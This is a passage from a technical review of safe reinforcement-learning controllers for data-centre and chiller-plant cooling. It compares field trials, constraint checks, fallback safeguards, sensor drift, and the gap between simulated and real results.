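If the operator lowers the limit from 25°C to 22°C, the room takes four steps, or 20 minutes, to cool to the new limit. It could never meet a limit of 17°C.

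The room stays above its new temperature limit for 20 minutes and then complies fully, whereas a system that has already used more than a newly reduced cumulative budget can never comply. A fair test of a new temperature limit would compare the time the controller took to meet it with the shortest time possible.

Operators can prepare for sudden changes by keeping a room cooler than it needs to be, which uses more energy. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells cooling control, says this is common in liquid-cooled AI data centres, where conventional controllers respond to a jump in heat three to five minutes late. In a press release, it claims that its reinforcement learning agent responds to the servers' power use instead and makes temperature overshoots 75% to 80% smaller. A smaller overshoot may still exceed the limit.

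### Two trials in working plants

| | Luo and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | A university campus and a mixed-use commercial building | Two server rooms with 10 and 11 cooling units |
| What the controller set | 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps | Each unit's fan speed and water valve |
| Limits on readings | Rejected actions with a predicted violation | Penalised high temperatures in training |
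| Conventional control | Rule-based controller, ready to take over | PID controllers on the units not yet handed over |
| Length | Three months per site, on alternate days | Over 2,000 hours in total |
| Energy saved | 9% and 13% | 14% to 21%, cooling units only |
| Violations | About as frequent as under the rule-based controller | None |

Every five minutes, Luo and colleagues' system generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings. All of them satisfy 59 limits on the settings themselves, which the system can guarantee. There are also 24 limits on readings, which it can only predict. For each of these, ten neural networks predict the most extreme value over the next 15 minutes. With an upper limit $u$, an action passes if

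$$\mu + \sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average predicted peak is 44.5°F. The action passes if $\sigma$ is 0.3 but fails if it is 0.8. The system then usually picks the passing action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for uncertainty.

Because the limit enters only at this check, an operator can change it without retraining the networks, as happened during the trial. Sometimes the limits conflicted and no action passed. At other times, the limits prevented the learned controller from taking useful actions that the rule-based controller took. The facility managers had never before had to write their limits down so precisely. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, which supplied the building management system, to relax these limits. The violation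 rate therefore depends partly on which version of the limits was in force, and some violations by both controllers occurred because a limit was too tight.

Zhan and colleagues put the limit into the reward instead. For each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, training subtracts a multiple of

$$\ln\bigl(1 + e^{T - 25}\bigr),$$

where $T$ is the reading in degrees Celsius. The penalty rises smoothly through the limit, so exceeding it by a small amount costs little extra. It also adds up over sensors, which can favour a violation. If ten sensors all read 24°C, the room is within the limit and the penalties total 3.13. If nine read 22°C and one reads 27°C, the room breaks the limit but the total is only 2.56.

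The policy's inputs don't include the limit, so a new limit would require retraining, as a new budget does for a Lagrangian policy. Zhan and colleagues describe no change to the 25°C limit during the trial. The data centre's operator did control the number of cooling units under the policy, which rose from four per room to six and then to all of them.

The savings of 14% to 21% are reductions in the cooling units' energy use relative to the servers'. They leave out the chillers that supply the cold water, even though the policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the incoming water's temperature or the pumps' speed, which is reassuring but doesn't measure the chillers' energy use. The 21% figure compares 24 hours in November with seven and a half hours of PID control in May, but tests in the autumn, just before and after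 the policy took over, also showed a significant drop.

### How much of the safety came from the policy

At the chiller plants, a learned prediction was one of several protections. The building management system checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment. If a violation exceeded the tolerated amount, or no action passed the checks, control returned automatically to the rule-based controller. Trane and the research team could also switch the learned controller off by hand at any time. Hand-written rules set the number of chillers to run, because that decision needed the longest foresight and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

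Luo and colleagues did not test the system with any of these parts removed, because the trial was too short and conditions varied too much. They also don't report how often control returned to the rules. The similar violation rates are good evidence that the whole system was about as safe as the old one, but not that the learned policy would have been safe alone.

Google had described a similar arrangement for its own data centres in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), which lists eight protections, including limits set by the operators, a second check at the site and automatic return to conventional rules. It reports energy savings of about 30% but no violation figures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, though Luo and colleagues say their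 algorithm is similar to it.

Zhan and colleagues' policy had fewer protections. It wrote its commands directly to the cooling units, and the paper describes no check that could reject them and no automatic fallback. The team did test candidate policies offline first, and it smoothed the commands by averaging the policy's latest output with the previous four. This prevents abrupt changes but slows the response to an emergency. If the policy's output jumps to full cooling, the first command makes only a fifth of the change, and the rest takes another 20 minutes.

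For much of the trial, conventional controllers still ran most of the cooling units. In the longest continuous test, which lasted 14 days, the policy controlled four of the ten units in one room, and the other six could respond if the air became too warm. Runs in which the policy controlled every unit are better evidence about the policy, but those in the main energy comparison lasted only 24 hours in one room and about 55 hours in the other.

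The limit was also not very demanding. Temperatures stayed well below 25°C, and the PID controllers kept within the limit in their own 14-day test. Testing rival methods in the data centre would have risked violations, so Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers. They set a stricter limit of 22°C there because temperatures are easier to control in a small room. Their policy had no violations in three six-hour runs, while two other learned methods, CCA and CQL, performed poorly on safety. The choice of learned policy therefore affected safety, even though the cooling unit's own controller still ran the fan and compressor. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that reward penalties may not ensure safety in some special conditions.

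Checking a policy's actions before carrying them out may be more effective than relying on the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that first imitated an existing controller and then corrected its own actions before carrying them out. It had far fewer temperature violations than a system that relied on the reward. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes replacing any unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and testing policies on a simulated copy of the data centre before using them. The correction still needs a forecast to catch actions that cause overheating later.

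### Judging a system that never starts afresh

A server room runs with no natural end point, so its violation rate can't be a share of episodes, and a rate per hour or per year makes more sense. An advertiser at Meituan, by contrast, can judge each day separately. If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 13 a year in each room. A rare event, such as a pump failure on the hottest day of the year, may also not have happened during the trial.

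Continuous operation also makes controllers hard to compare, because each one starts from the temperatures the last one left. Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily and left out the first two hours after each switch, which makes the energy comparison fairer. But if the violation figures leave out the same hours, they miss a time when the plant may be unusually vulnerable. Gamble and Gao include a smooth transfer in their list of protections for this reason.

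The plant also changes. Dirt builds up in the chillers between cleanings, and sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, but each day added only about 300 new examples.

Sensor drift is a particular problem because the limits apply to readings, not true temperatures. In one plant, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, whose reading was limited to 45°F. The system learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the chiller's sensor was wrong. If the main sensor was wrong, the water was really at 47°F, and the controller broke the intended limit without any recorded violation.

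### Newer field trials

Newer learned controllers also still run on top of conventional ones. In a month-long home heating and cooling trial, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports energy savings of about 20.9%. The learned controller chose only the target temperature, and the manufacturer's controller ran the heat pump. The paper recommends discarding training data whenever the equipment carries out a different action from the one the policy chose. Otherwise, if another controller overrides a dangerous action, the policy could learn that the action is harmless.

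Training in a simulator avoids risk to the plant, and Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives thermal safety as one reason to do it. But the results may not carry over to a real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one, first in a calibrated simulation and then at the real plant. The supply deviation measures how far the delivered temperature was from its target.

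| | Rule-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Supply deviation, 90 simulated days | 1.1°C | 0.9°C |
| Supply deviation, three real days | 1.1°C | 3.5°C |
| Operating cost per kWh, simulated | 8.8 cents | 7.2 cents |
| Operating cost per kWh, real | 8.3 cents | 8.6 cents |

The learned controller did better than the rule-based controller on both measures in simulation, but worse on both at the plant. The plant trial lasted only three days, so the small difference in cost could be due to chance or weather. The difference in deviation is harder to attribute to either, because the learned controller's deviation was more than three times the rule-based controller's.
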